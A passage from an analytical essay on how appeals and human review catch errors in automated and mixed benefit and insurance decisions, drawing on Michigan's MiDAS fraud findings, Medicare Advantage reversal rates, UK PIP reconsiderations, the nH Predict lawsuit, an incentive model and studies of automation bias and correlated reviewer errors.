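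Compensation took longer, and came through another case, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, which began in 2015. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that claimants could recover damages, as Michigan Public (2022) reported. The state then agreed to pay $20 million, and a court approved the settlement in January 2024. Carr describes people who had lost homes or gone bankrupt in the meantime. The settlement covered only people whose money the state had seized on or after 9 March 2015. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, about 40,000 people had been accused, but the lawyers listed about 8,100 as eligible claimants. Carr puts the number of plaintiffs at about 3,000.

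Cahoo and others had also tried to sue on behalf of some 67,000 people. The judge refused to allow this because their experiences with MiDAS differed too much, so each person would have had to sue separately. Michigan has since banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

### Refusals that nobody appeals

Few deployers re-examine decisions that people did not appeal. Usually the only available figures are how many people appealed and how many of them won, so most errors go uncounted.

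Medicare Advantage is the privately run part of Medicare, the US public health insurance scheme for older and disabled people. Its members often need their insurer's approval before treatment. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these refusals to the insurer, which fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those appealed. The data cover all refusals, whether or not AI was involved, so they don't measure AI's accuracy.

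The arithmetic is short:

4,100,000 × 0.115 ≈ 471,500 appeals

471,500 × 0.807 ≈ 380,000 reversals

Insurers reversed about 9% of their refusals. Nobody appealed 3.6 million of the refusals, and the data don't show how many of those were wrong.

The share of a deployer's wrong decisions that stand depends on how many of the people who receive them appeal and how often the reviewer then corrects the mistake.

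Share of errors left standing = 1 − (appeal rate among wrong decisions × chance that review corrects them)

If half of the people with wrong decisions appeal and the reviewer corrects 80% of those errors, 60% of all the errors remain (1 − 0.5 × 0.8). If only 11.5% appeal, the same reviewer leaves about 91%, and a perfect one would still leave 88.5%. With so few appeals, a deployer would correct more errors by getting wrongly refused people to appeal than by training its reviewers better.

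The formula uses the appeal rate among wrong decisions, which nobody knows. KFF's 11.5% is the appeal rate among all refusals. The table shows how much this difference matters. It assumes that insurers decided every appeal correctly, so all 380,000 reversed refusals were wrong and all the upheld ones were right.

| If this share of unappealed refusals was wrong | Wrong refusals that nobody appealed | Share of all wrong refusals left standing |
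|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 5% | 181,000 | 32% |
| 20% | 726,000 | 66% |
| 80.7% | 2.9 million | 89% |

KFF's figures fit every row. In the first row, everyone with a wrong refusal appealed, and in the last, the people who appealed had no better cases than those who didn't. Both are unlikely. Doctors can often tell when a request has little support, and they may let those refusals stand. But a doctor with a good case may give up because nobody in the practice has time to write the appeal, or a patient may pay for the treatment or go without. The true number could be anywhere from very few to millions.

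### When internal review is compulsory

In Britain, people who want to challenge a decision about Personal Independence Payment (PIP), the main disability benefit for working-age adults, must ask the Department for Work and Pensions to reconsider it before they can go to a tribunal. This step is called mandatory reconsideration. PIP decisions are mainly human decisions, in which a health professional assesses the claimant and a case manager at the department decides. They are still useful evidence about compulsory internal review because the department tracks what happens to each decision afterwards.

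DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) covers 3.6 million initial decisions in England and Wales from January 2021 to December 2025. By March 2026, claimants had asked the department to reconsider 20% of them. Of the reconsiderations it completed, the department changed the award in 16%, and 34% led to an appeal. The department conceded 19% of those appeals before the hearing. Of the decisions that went to a hearing, tribunals changed 65% in the claimant's favour. These decisions overturned at a hearing were 3% of all initial decisions.

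Reconsideration corrects some errors fairly quickly. The median time for a new claim was 43 days in April 2026, although it had been much longer three months earlier. Tribunals are slower, and the average benefit appeal that ended between April and June 2026 had lasted 37 weeks, according to *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). Tribunals then had 129,000 such appeals open, and they changed 67% of decisions in the PIP hearings they held in those months. The department also had a queue of 71,000 PIP reconsiderations in October 2026, according to a written answer to UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits* (2026).

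The internal stage still misses many wrong decisions. It changed at most about 114,000 initial decisions. Tribunal hearings changed roughly 108,000, and the department changed almost 50,000 more after the claimant had lodged an appeal. So more people got a better result after appealing than at the stage that was supposed to make an appeal unnecessary. Not all of these cases were necessarily mistakes by the reviewer, because the tribunal may have heard evidence that the department never had. The department's own late changes are harder to excuse, because it had already had a chance to reconsider.

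A larger group stopped after reconsideration. About 60% of the people who got nothing from it had not gone on to a tribunal by March 2026, even assuming that everyone who did appeal had also got nothing from it. Some probably accepted that the department was right, and others may have been too ill or too tired to continue. The tribunal's 65% can't simply be applied to them, for the same reason that the insurers' 80.7% can't be applied to unappealed refusals, but it would be surprising if none of them would have won.

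The way the department runs reconsiderations can also change their results. In 2019 it began contacting claimants, where appropriate, to ask for more evidence. The share of reconsiderations that changed an award rose from 23% in January to 39% in December. Some claimants had helpful evidence but had not known to send it until they were asked. The share fell again during and after the pandemic.

The share of changed awards jumped again in July 2021, after events similar to those in Michigan. The department had changed the time allowed for returning a claim form and automatically refused people who missed the deadline. Many of them then asked for reconsideration. A reviewer in Britain could undo the effect of a missed form, but in Michigan, people who had not seen the questionnaire often missed the notice of appeal as well.

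### How to read a reversal rate

The reversal rate is the share of contested decisions that a reviewer changes, fully or partly, in favour of the person who complained. It can differ greatly from the share of all decisions that are wrong, mainly because the people who appeal are not a random sample. An insurer with a reversal rate of 80% may still get most of its decisions right, and an agency with a rate of 5% may make mistakes often.

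George Priest and Benjamin Klein's *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984) is the classic account of which lawsuits reach trial. Each side estimates its chances in court, and they settle unless the plaintiff is so much more optimistic than the defendant that a trial seems worth its cost. When the facts clearly favour one side, the two estimates are similar and the case settles. Trials therefore come mostly from close cases, where small misjudgments can make the estimates differ widely. If both sides have the same amount at stake and judge their chances equally well, plaintiffs should win about half of the trials. This would be true whether defendants usually behave well or badly, so the share of trials that plaintiffs win is poor evidence about the disputes that settled.

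Appeals against a benefits agency or an insurer often involve no bargaining, and only the person affected decides whether to continue. That can push the reversal rate well above one half. Suppose an insurer makes 10,000 refusals, of which 100 are wrong. If 80 of the wrongly refused patients appeal, along with 20 others, a perfect reviewer will reverse 80% of the appeals, although the insurer was wrong only 1% of the time. British disability appeals are closer to Priest and Klein's model, because the department can concede before a hearing. If it concedes its weakest cases, the tribunal's reversal rate will fall.

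KFF notes that a reversal may also mean the original request lacked the paperwork to justify the treatment. The insurer may have been right to refuse based on what it had, but the patient still waited for care that the insurer eventually approved. Whether the refusal counts as an error depends on who was responsible for the missing paperwork. If an insurer refuses a request because it lacks a scan that the insurer's form didn't ask for, the design of the form is at fault.

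The reversal rate also depends on the reviewer. One who approves every appeal to clear a backlog reverses 100% of the decisions appealed, and one who copies the first decision without reading the file reverses none. Among Medicare Advantage insurers, reversal rates in 2024 ranged from 51.0% at Kaiser, which generally operates its own hospitals, to 95.5% at Centene. Centene also refused an unusually large share of requests, 12.3%. The data don't show whether it refuses too readily and then corrects itself, asks for more documents at the start, or reviews appeals more generously.

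A reversal rate is more useful when it can be compared with another reviewer's rate for the same kind of decision. The gap between 16% at reconsideration and 65% at a tribunal hearing is too large to ignore, even though the people who reach the tribunal are a selected group. A sudden change in one deployer's rate is also worth investigating, as the British jump in 2021 shows. A very high rate means something is going wrong before the appeal, in the decision, the paperwork or both.

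Somebody has to examine uncontested decisions to find out how many errors remain. *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (Open Minds, 2017) reports that the state auditor found only 8% of appeals upheld the fraud finding. That is close to the 7% of findings that survived the state's own first review. The appeals gave a fair idea of the errors in the rest, perhaps because almost every finding was wrong, which left little room for selection. With a more accurate system, the two figures could differ widely.

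A deployer can estimate how many unappealed decisions were wrong by reviewing a random sample. If Medicare Advantage insurers drew 1,000 of the 3.6 million unappealed refusals at random and reviewed them properly, they could estimate the share that were wrong to within about three percentage points. They would first have to collect the missing medical records, and the estimate's accuracy would depend on how well the reviewers judged each case.

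## What the institution gains or loses when its reviewer reverses a decision

A health insurer has to pay for treatment when its reviewer reverses a refusal, and keeps the money when she upholds it, unless the patient takes the case further and wins. The reviewer may never think about this, but the managers who set her targets and the time she can spend on each file have a reason to. A simple model shows how strong the temptation to uphold refusals can be and what would reduce it.

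### When it is cheaper to uphold a wrong decision

The model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. An insurer has wrongly refused a treatment that costs B. If its reviewer reverses the refusal, the insurer pays B. If she upholds it, the insurer pays nothing for now. There is a chance p that the case goes to an outside body, and a chance q that this body then corrects the error. If it does, the insurer pays B plus an extra cost L for losing, such as legal fees, interest or a fine.

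Expected cost of upholding = p × q × (B + L)

Upholding is therefore cheaper than reversing unless

L > B × (1 − pq) / pq

Suppose the treatment costs $5,000 (B), one patient in ten takes an upheld refusal to the outside body (p = 0.1), and that body corrects 60% of the errors it sees (q = 0.6). If losing there costs the insurer an extra $1,000, upholding a wrong refusal costs it $360 on average, while reversing the refusal costs $5,000. Reversing would be cheaper only if the extra cost of losing exceeded about $78,000, or 15.7 times B.

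Automatic referral is a rule that sends every case the deployer upholds to an outside reviewer without any action by the person affected. It raises p to 1, which sharply lowers the threshold to about 0.67 times B, or $3,333. The extra cost in this example is only $1,000, so upholding costs the insurer $3,600 on average, still less than the $5,000 it owes. As long as the outside reviewer misses some errors, an insurer that has to pay only what it owed plus a little more does better by waiting to see whether the error is caught.

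The deployer also has some control over p. Michigan's unemployment agency kept p low with confusing notices and a phone line that could not transfer calls, whether or not anyone intended that result. In *Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct*, the writer Matthew Zachary (2026) describes the same effect in American insurance. He argues that if an extra form makes some patients give up, the form has economic value, even if no executive planned it.

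Upholding a wrong decision is less attractive than the formula suggests, because the model leaves out several reasons to reverse it. Most reviewers want to get cases right, and doctors and officials have professional duties that don't depend on the cost. An insurer known for refusing valid claims may lose customers, and a regulator that notices a pattern of such refusals can impose penalties far larger than any single claim.

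The model also leaves out an effect in the other direction, which matters especially for automated systems. If the agency rules that the program mishandled Helen Marsh's late wages, it could have to reopen every similar case and lose B many times over. It can avoid most of that loss by paying Helen and treating her payslips as a special case. The model would then predict that the agency is generous to individuals who complain but very reluctant to admit a fault in the software.

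The model also assumes that the reviewer knows the refusal is wrong. Usually she has to find the error first, which takes time. An institution with little to fear from an outside body has little reason to pay for that time. The financial incentive is therefore more likely to lead to hurried reviews than to reviewers knowingly upholding bad decisions.

### Automatic referral in American health insurance

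American health insurance offers a rough test of the model, because some of its programmes have automatic referral and others don't. In Medicare Advantage, when an insurer upholds its own refusal, the case goes automatically to an outside body called the Independent Review Entity, and the insurer must authorise the treatment if that body disagrees. Medicaid, the public scheme for people with low incomes, also relies largely on private insurers, and in both programmes the insurer receives a fixed sum for each member and pays for the treatments it approves out of its own funds. But neither Medicaid nor the marketplaces where people buy their own insurance under the Affordable Care Act have automatic medical review by an outsider.

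KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) compares the three markets using figures that 14 large insurers published for 2025. The figures cover non-urgent requests for approval before treatment, whether or not software played a part in the refusal. Insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid and 43% in the marketplaces.

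The US health department's Office of Inspector General had found a much wider gap a few years earlier. Its report *High Rates of Prior Authorization Denials by Some Plans* (2023) covers 115 Medicaid plans in 37 states, with 29.8 million members. In 2019 these plans fully or partly reversed 36% of the refusals that members appealed, while Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 82%. The inspectors suggested a "sentinel effect", in which insurers may check refusals more carefully when they know an outsider will see every one they uphold. They also noted that the outside reviewer, the Independent Review Entity, then reversed only 9% of the cases it received, as one would expect if insurers had already corrected most of their mistakes.

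The inspectors' figures can replace the invented values of p and q in the model.

| Route to an outside body | Upheld refusals that went further (p) | Share of those reversed (q) | Extra cost of losing (L) needed to make reversing cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example, on request | 10% | 60% | 15.7 × B |
| Invented example, automatic | 100% | 60% | 0.67 × B |
| Medicaid, state hearing | 2% | 38% | about 131 × B |
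| Medicaid, outside medical review (14 states) | 5% | 46% | about 42 × B |
| Medicare Advantage, automatic | 100% | 9% | about 10 × B |

The last three thresholds are probably too high. In the model, q is the chance that the outside body corrects a refusal that was wrong, but the real percentages also include refusals that were right. This matters most in Medicare Advantage. If insurers there had already reversed nearly all of their bad refusals, few of the remaining cases deserved reversal, and the 9% is a poor guide to how often the outside body would correct a plainly wrong refusal that an insurer had upheld.

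Automatic referral also corrects errors directly, even if it does nothing to change how insurers behave. In the 14 states that offered outside medical review in Medicaid, only 5% of upheld refusals reached it and reviewers reversed 46% of those, so they corrected about 2 in every 100 refusals that insurers had upheld. In Medicare Advantage, the Independent Review Entity reversed a much smaller share of the cases it reviewed, but it corrected 9 in every 100 upheld refusals, about four times the Medicaid rate, because they were referred to it automatically.

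It is harder to tell how far automatic referral explains the insurers' own reversal rates. Medicare Advantage mainly serves older people, who ask for different treatments than members in the other markets. Missing paperwork could also produce the gap in reversal rates, if it causes a larger share of refusals in Medicare Advantage than in those markets.

Reversal rates also differ more between insurers within one market than between markets, so a company's own policies evidently matter a great deal. In Medicare Advantage, Kaiser reversed 40% of contested refusals and Centene more than 90%, although the same automatic referral applies to both. In Medicaid, where no outsider automatically checks an insurer's decisions, UnitedHealth reversed 81%, while the other large insurers with usable data reversed between 22% and 48%.

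The gap between Medicare Advantage and Medicaid was 46 percentage points in the 2019 data and 20 points in the 2025 data, although their referral rules differed throughout. The two comparisons cover different insurers and count appeals differently, so some of the change may not be real. If the change is real, something other than automatic referral strongly influences these rates.

The 2025 figures may also include external appeals. KFF points out that federal guidance, apparently added in early 2026, tells insurers to combine these with internal appeals. If the Independent Review Entity still reverses 9% of its cases, and each request counts once however many stages it goes through, a combined rate of 67% means that insurers themselves reversed about 64%. If each stage counts as a separate appeal, they reversed about 79%, close to the 2024 figure. Either way, the reversal rate for Medicare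 Advantage insurers is still much higher. KFF also had to weight insurers by membership, because most did not publish how many appeals they had received.

Even if automatic referral raises the reversal rate, insurers may not be judging cases better. Preparing a file for an outside reviewer costs money whether the refusal was right or wrong. If that work costs $150 and the treatment costs $100, the insurer saves money by approving the treatment without checking whether the patient needs it. Patients may welcome that approval, but it shouldn't count as a corrected error.

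The sentinel effect is plausible and fits the model, but the evidence for it comes from comparing programmes that differ in many other ways. The evidence would be much stronger if a state introduced automatic referral in Medicaid and the same insurers then reversed more of their refusals there, with no similar change in neighbouring states. The HHS Office of Inspector General recommended that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge of both programmes, require all states to adopt automatic referral. CMS did not say whether it agreed. States that offered no outside medical review mostly cited a lack of resources or thought the insurers' own appeals were good enough.

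### Insurers that decide claims and pay them

US courts have long known about this conflict of interest and have mostly taken it into account rather than forbidding it. The leading case, *Metropolitan Life v. Glenn* (2008), involved no automation. Wanda Glenn worked for Sears and had a heart condition that left her tired and short of breath. MetLife ran and insured her employer's disability plan, so it decided which claims were valid and paid them itself.

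For the first 24 months, Glenn only had to show that she couldn't do her own job, and MetLife paid her benefits. It also directed her to a law firm that would help her apply for federal disability benefits, which required her to be unable to do almost any job. She won, and three-quarters of the back payment went to MetLife, which was entitled to offset it against what it had paid her. The lawyers took the rest. After 24 months, the Sears plan applied a test similar in strictness to the federal one. MetLife decided that Glenn could do a desk job and stopped paying.

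MetLife argued that an insurer has less of a conflict than an employer that pays claims itself, because the insurer sets its premiums to cover the claims it expects and may lose customers if it handles claims badly. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the Supreme Court accepted that there was a difference but still found a conflict. The customer is usually the employer, who is buying insurance for other people and may care more about a low price than about accurate decisions. That weakens the argument about losing customers, at least for insurance that people get through their jobs.

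The Court was more cautious about the remedy. Many employee plans give the administrator discretion to decide who qualifies, and judges then defer to its decision unless it abused that discretion. The Court kept this deference even where the administrator has a conflict of interest, and told judges to treat the conflict as one factor among several, which can decide a close case. The conflict should count for more if the insurer has a history of biased decisions, and for less, "perhaps to the vanishing point", if the insurer separates its claims staff from those who manage its finances, or penalises inaccurate decisions whichever side they favour.

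Practical limits influenced this choice. The Court cited an estimate that plans refused health claims from 1.9 million people a year, while all the federal courts together received about 257,500 civil cases, so judges could not have decided even a fifth of those claims afresh. Glenn won partly because of the conflict, and partly because MetLife had ignored the official finding it had profited from and had failed to give its own experts all of her doctors' reports.

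In the model, deference lowers q, because a judge may leave a wrong refusal in place if it was reasonable. The extra cost of losing may also be small. The law professor Amy Monahan writes in *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* (2026) that ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, has "notoriously limited remedies". If an insurer that loses in court has to pay little more than the original claim, L is close to zero, and under the formula the insurer has no financial reason to reverse a wrong refusal early. *Glenn* gives insurers a reason to separate their staff only if they expect to be in court.

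### Rules for the people who hear appeals

eCFR's *Claims procedure*, the federal rule for employee plans, requires an appeal against a health plan's refusal to go to someone who did not make the first decision and does not work under the person who did. The reviewer may not defer to that decision. If the refusal was based on a medical judgment, the reviewer must consult a health professional with suitable training who did not advise on the refusal and does not work under anyone who did.

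For disability benefits only, the same rule bars plans from basing hiring, pay, promotion or dismissal on how likely someone is to support a refusal. A companion rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *29 CFR § 2590.715–2719* (2021), extends this ban to most health plans. Together, the rules prohibit the crudest version of the conflict, in which a reviewer earns more by refusing more claims.

Assigning a reviewer who is new to the case and paid a fixed salary doesn't change the institution's own incentive. An insurer that saves $5,000 by refusing a claim still saves it if that reviewer upholds the refusal. The insurer can also encourage refusals by rewarding speed. If a reviewer needs ten minutes to confirm a refusal and an hour to justify reversing it, a target of 30 cases a day encourages her to confirm, even though nobody's pay depends on the outcome.

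The companion rule also gives patients a right to outside review of medical judgments. Under the federal version of the process, the plan must contract with at least three review organisations and assign cases by rotation or another unbiased method. The plan may not reward reviewers for supporting refusals, and they must decide each case afresh. But the patient has to request the review, usually within four months, so p will be well below 1.

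The bans on biased pay also do not clearly apply to software, because they cover decisions about "any individual", such as a claims adjudicator or a medical expert. An insurer could pay its reviewers neutrally and still buy a program because it expects the program to save money. If its employees are then under pressure to agree with the program, the financial incentive still influences the decision through the program.

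### The dispute over nH Predict

A current lawsuit makes this allegation against UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer. The suit concerns nH Predict, a program from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth that predicts how much care patients will need after a hospital stay. The plaintiffs include the estate of a patient, Gene Lokken, and want to represent other members. They allege that UnitedHealth used the program in place of doctors' judgment to refuse care in nursing facilities. UnitedHealth denies using it to decide what the insurance covers. No court has yet ruled on the merits.

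According to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), federal law displaced several of the claims against UnitedHealth. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith survived because UnitedHealth had promised in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The central question is now whether the company kept that promise, which is a narrower question than whether the program's predictions were accurate.

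The plaintiffs also allege that more than 90% of appealed refusals were reversed, as Zachary reports. Even if this is true, it doesn't show how many of all the refusals were wrong. The court order cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing suggests a link, but the company could have changed other policies in the same period.

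Better evidence about incentives may come from the documents that the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over in March 2026. They include:

- records of how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions
- the savings that UnitedHealth expected on this kind of care when it bought naviHealth
- performance reviews, pay and disciplinary records, back to November 2017, for the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about care
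- the work of the company's internal AI review board on the program

If employees lost pay or got into trouble for departing from the program's predictions, the third group of records should show it. The court considered the program's source code, data and rules irrelevant to a claim about a broken promise, and did not order the company to disclose them. The plaintiffs may therefore learn a lot about why UnitedHealth wanted the program, but much less about whether its individual predictions were any good.

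How the plaintiffs calculate their losses also matters for the model. Their main theory in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) is that members overpaid for their insurance because they paid for a review of claims that they did not get. A member could have overpaid without appealing, or even without needing care. If the theory succeeds, UnitedHealth's liability will no longer depend on how many patients challenged their refusals, so keeping p low would not protect it.

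In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked to add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs replied that it was far too late. The magistrate judge's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for permission to sue on behalf of all the affected members. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, four years after it began.

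UnitedHealth has meanwhile published audits of its own business practices. The latest, from November 2026, examined how its insurance arm writes the medical policies that staff use to approve or refuse care, and found only minor faults. Parduhn (2026) points out in *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials* that the audit did not examine how the company applies those policies to the more than 48 million people in its plans. The lawsuit, however, is about what happened to individual claims. An institution that commissions its own audit chooses what the audit covers, so it can leave out the questions whose answers could cost it the most.

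### Testing the software before anyone appeals

The law professor Jennifer Oliva thinks appeals and lawsuits are the wrong place to start. *Regulating Healthcare Coverage Algorithms in the Shadow of ERISA*, which she posted in 2026, argues that developers train coverage algorithms on data chosen to contain costs, and use trade secrecy to keep outsiders from examining them. According to Monahan, who reviewed the article favourably, Oliva wants states to regulate the software much as the US regulates high-risk medical devices. A new state office with data scientists and health researchers would test a program before any insurer could use it, and monitor it afterwards. Vendors would have to disclose enough information for patients to appeal, and patients could sue the vendors.

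Oliva aims these duties at vendors because ERISA overrides many state laws that relate to employee health plans, but states can generally regulate the products those plans buy. She concedes that courts might reject this distinction, in which case employers that insure their own staff would escape the rules.

Every kind of appeal, including automatic referral, begins only after a refusal. Her proposal addresses this weakness by keeping a program that fails its test from refusing anyone. But a test measures how a program performs on average, or in the situations the testers thought of. It doesn't show whether the program is right about a particular patient, and it doesn't stop managers from turning a good prediction into a quota. Testing would reduce the number of errors that reach a reviewer, but the insurer would still gain by upholding those that did.

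### A vendor with a share of the savings

In January 2026 CMS began the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, a pilot in which technology companies use AI to screen treatment requests and earn more when Medicare spends less. It covers six states and applies to traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself and which had required little prior approval. The companies screen requests for a short list of treatments that CMS considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes and some knee operations. A licensed clinician has to make any refusal, so these are mixed decisions.

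CMS pays each company a share of the spending that its reviews avert, adjusted for measures of quality. Unlike an insurer, the company never pays for the treatment. Suppose its share is 10%. If it wrongly refuses a $5,000 treatment and the refusal stands, it earns $500. If someone later reverses the refusal and CMS withholds the $500, the company loses only money it should never have received. Without a separate penalty for wrong refusals, the company can therefore gain from a doubtful refusal at very little risk.

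Formal appeals go to the contractor that handles Medicare's claims, then to an independent contractor, and then to an administrative law judge. The company doesn't decide them, which is an advantage over the usual arrangement in private insurance. But a doctor can't appeal against a refusal of prior approval itself. She can send the request back to the same company as often as she likes, or treat the patient, bill Medicare and appeal when it refuses to pay. Few doctors will want to perform an expensive procedure without knowing whether anyone will pay for it. Many disputes will therefore probably end with the company that made the first decision, and the appeal figures won't include patients whose doctors give up.

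### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid the auditors

The American evidence can't separate the effect of incentives from other differences between insurers. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat that could, though it involved factory pollution and no AI. Gujarat required heavily polluting factories to have outside auditors measure their emissions every year and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported high emissions could expect to lose the client.

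The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 factories and randomly chose about half for a new system, while the rest kept the old one. Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers remeasured a random sample of the same chimneys and pipes. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

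Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke. The engineers' measurements put the true figure at 59%. Far more of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit than one would expect by chance. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as legal when it wasn't. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more truthful under the new one, so the change did not come only from replacing dishonest people with honest ones. The factories then reduced their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, with most of the improvement among the worst polluters.

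Much of this also applies to outside reviewers that a deployer chooses and pays, such as those that hear health insurance appeals or decide disputes for online platforms. The federal rule that requires health plans to rotate cases among at least three organisations resembles Gujarat's random assignment. But the plan still signs the contracts, and can decline to renew with a reviewer that reverses too many of its decisions. Paying reviewers from a central fund would remove that threat. The Gujarat trial changed several things at once, though, so its main results can't show whether rotation alone would have had much effect.

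The Gujarat evidence is a weaker guide to internal reviewers. They don't compete for clients, and there is no reason to think they falsify their findings as Gujarat's auditors did. A salaried clerk who upholds a wrong decision has more often missed the mistake than lied about it, and better incentives will help only if she has the time and evidence to find it.

The repeat measurements are the hardest part to copy. An engineer can return to a chimney with a second instrument and learn roughly what the first auditor should have reported. A second clerk could check Helen Marsh's benefit in much the same way, using her payslips and the regulations. But when an insurer has refused three more weeks in a nursing facility, two competent doctors may disagree about whether the patient needed them, and an accuracy bonus would then reward agreement with whoever does the checking. If the checkers work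 for the insurer, or rely on the same program as the reviewer, the bonus may reward the reviewer for repeating the insurer's or the program's mistakes.

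## Whether the second look is independent of the first

A reviewer who is independent of the first decision can still repeat its mistake. Helen Marsh's clerk had played no part in stopping the benefit and was not paid more for upholding that decision. But if Helen had sent in the form without her payslips, the clerk would have had only the employer's report to go on. Its figure of £2,400 is more than £1,200, so she could have made the same mistake as the software.

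A reviewer can take over a system's error in several ways. She may see its answer before forming her own view, then look for reasons to agree. She may rely on the same records the system used. She may apply the same faulty rule, as Michigan's employees did with unreturned questionnaires. Or she may ask an AI model for advice, possibly the same model that made the first decision.

Sending the appeal outside the agency does not prevent any of this. A tribunal that received only the agency's file would see the pay report but not the payslips, so it would be more likely than a clerk who had both to repeat the software's error. In Helen's case, the payslips contributed more to the review's independence than the clerk's position in the agency.

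### A thousand wrong decisions

Two decision-makers have correlated errors if they tend to go wrong on the same cases, so that the second rarely catches the first one's mistakes. Suppose 1,000 people appeal, and the system was wrong about all of them. A reviewer who errs 10% of the time, whether or not the system was right, corrects 900 of the decisions. Another reviewer uses the system's data and follows its rules, so she errs on 60% of these cases and corrects only 400.

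Her employer may not notice the difference. Suppose the 1,000 errors came from 10,000 decisions, and the deployer tests both reviewers on all 10,000.

| Reviewer | Wrong decisions she misses (of 1,000) | Correct decisions she wrongly reverses (of 9,000) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors independent of the system's | 100 | 900 | 90% |
| Errors correlated with the system's | 600 | 400 | 90% |

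A reviewer whose errors correlate with the AI system's misses more of its mistakes, but she makes up for this by leaving more of its correct decisions alone. To tell her apart from a reviewer whose errors are independent, the deployer would have to test both on decisions it already knows to be wrong, for example by planting some in their caseload.

If the system and the reviewer have the same overall error rate, e, the chance that the reviewer repeats one of the system's errors depends on the correlation between their errors, ρ. The correlation is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical.

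P(reviewer wrong | system wrong) = e + ρ(1 − e)

With an error rate of 10%, a correlation of 0.56 gives the 60% in the example.

Correlated errors also limit how much further stages of review can correct. If the 100 people whom the first reviewer failed could appeal to a second reviewer whose errors were equally independent, about 10 wrong decisions would remain. If the other 600 appealed to someone with exactly the same blind spots as their first reviewer, all 600 wrong decisions would remain.

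### How people respond to a program's answer

Many laws rely on a person to catch a program's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies, including laws, bills and guidance documents. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, 14 stress that staff may depart from its advice, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Twelve of the laws and bills give people a right to have a human reconsider an automated decision.

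Green found little evidence that people can do what these policies require. People often follow a program's advice even when other evidence contradicts it, a habit called automation bias. London police who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it, and explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more. When people do overrule a program, they often make the outcome worse. American judges have regularly detained defendants whom a risk assessment tool recommended releasing.

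Part of the problem is that agencies often adopt a program because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions. Green argues that judging someone else's prediction is harder than making one's own. This is a strong objection to asking a clerk whether a risk score of 7 should have been a 5. It is weaker in a case like Helen's, where the clerk had nothing to predict and only needed to read three payslips and a regulation.

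Most of the research Green cites also concerns people who see a program's advice before anyone has complained about it. A reviewer on appeal knows that somebody thinks the answer is wrong, and she often has evidence that the program lacked. That should make her more alert, although she may grow used to groundless complaints.

Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* that studies of experienced staff at work have more mixed results. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare workers use a risk score when they decide which calls to investigate. They were less likely to follow the score when the software had displayed a wrong one, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Green also mentions this case, as an exception. By contrast, Lee and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which people monitoring a program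 were less likely to step in on its least accurate recommendations.

### Two trials that found no effect

Lee and colleagues ran an experiment at a selective American university that received 19,545 applications in one admissions round. They built two models that predicted an applicant's chance of admission about equally well but gave different scores, on a scale of one to ten, to 73% of applicants. For each application, they randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see.

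If the officers had relied heavily on the score, applicants would have been admitted more often when the officers saw the higher of the models' scores. Among the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.21).

The result is reassuring, but some influence is still possible. The data rule out an average effect of much more than one percentage point, but only about 4% of these applicants got in, so an effect of one percentage point would have meant a quarter more admissions. Also, the two scores were just one step apart in 45% of the disagreements.

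An appeal differs from this setting in ways that probably matter. The officers read essays and recommendation letters, and the university presented the score as a rough guide to which files deserved attention. A benefits reviewer sees a decision that her own agency has already made and acted on. The experiment also had no right answers, so it can't show whether the officers would have noticed a score that was plainly wrong.

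The other trial tested anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a starting point when new information arrives. In *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023), Liu, Jecmen and colleagues asked 108 researchers to review an invented computer science paper. One group saw an animated graph in which the paper's method worked well. The other saw a frozen frame that made the method look almost useless. After the second group had submitted their scores, the experimenters told them that a technical fault had frozen the graph, showed them the full version and let them revise their scores.

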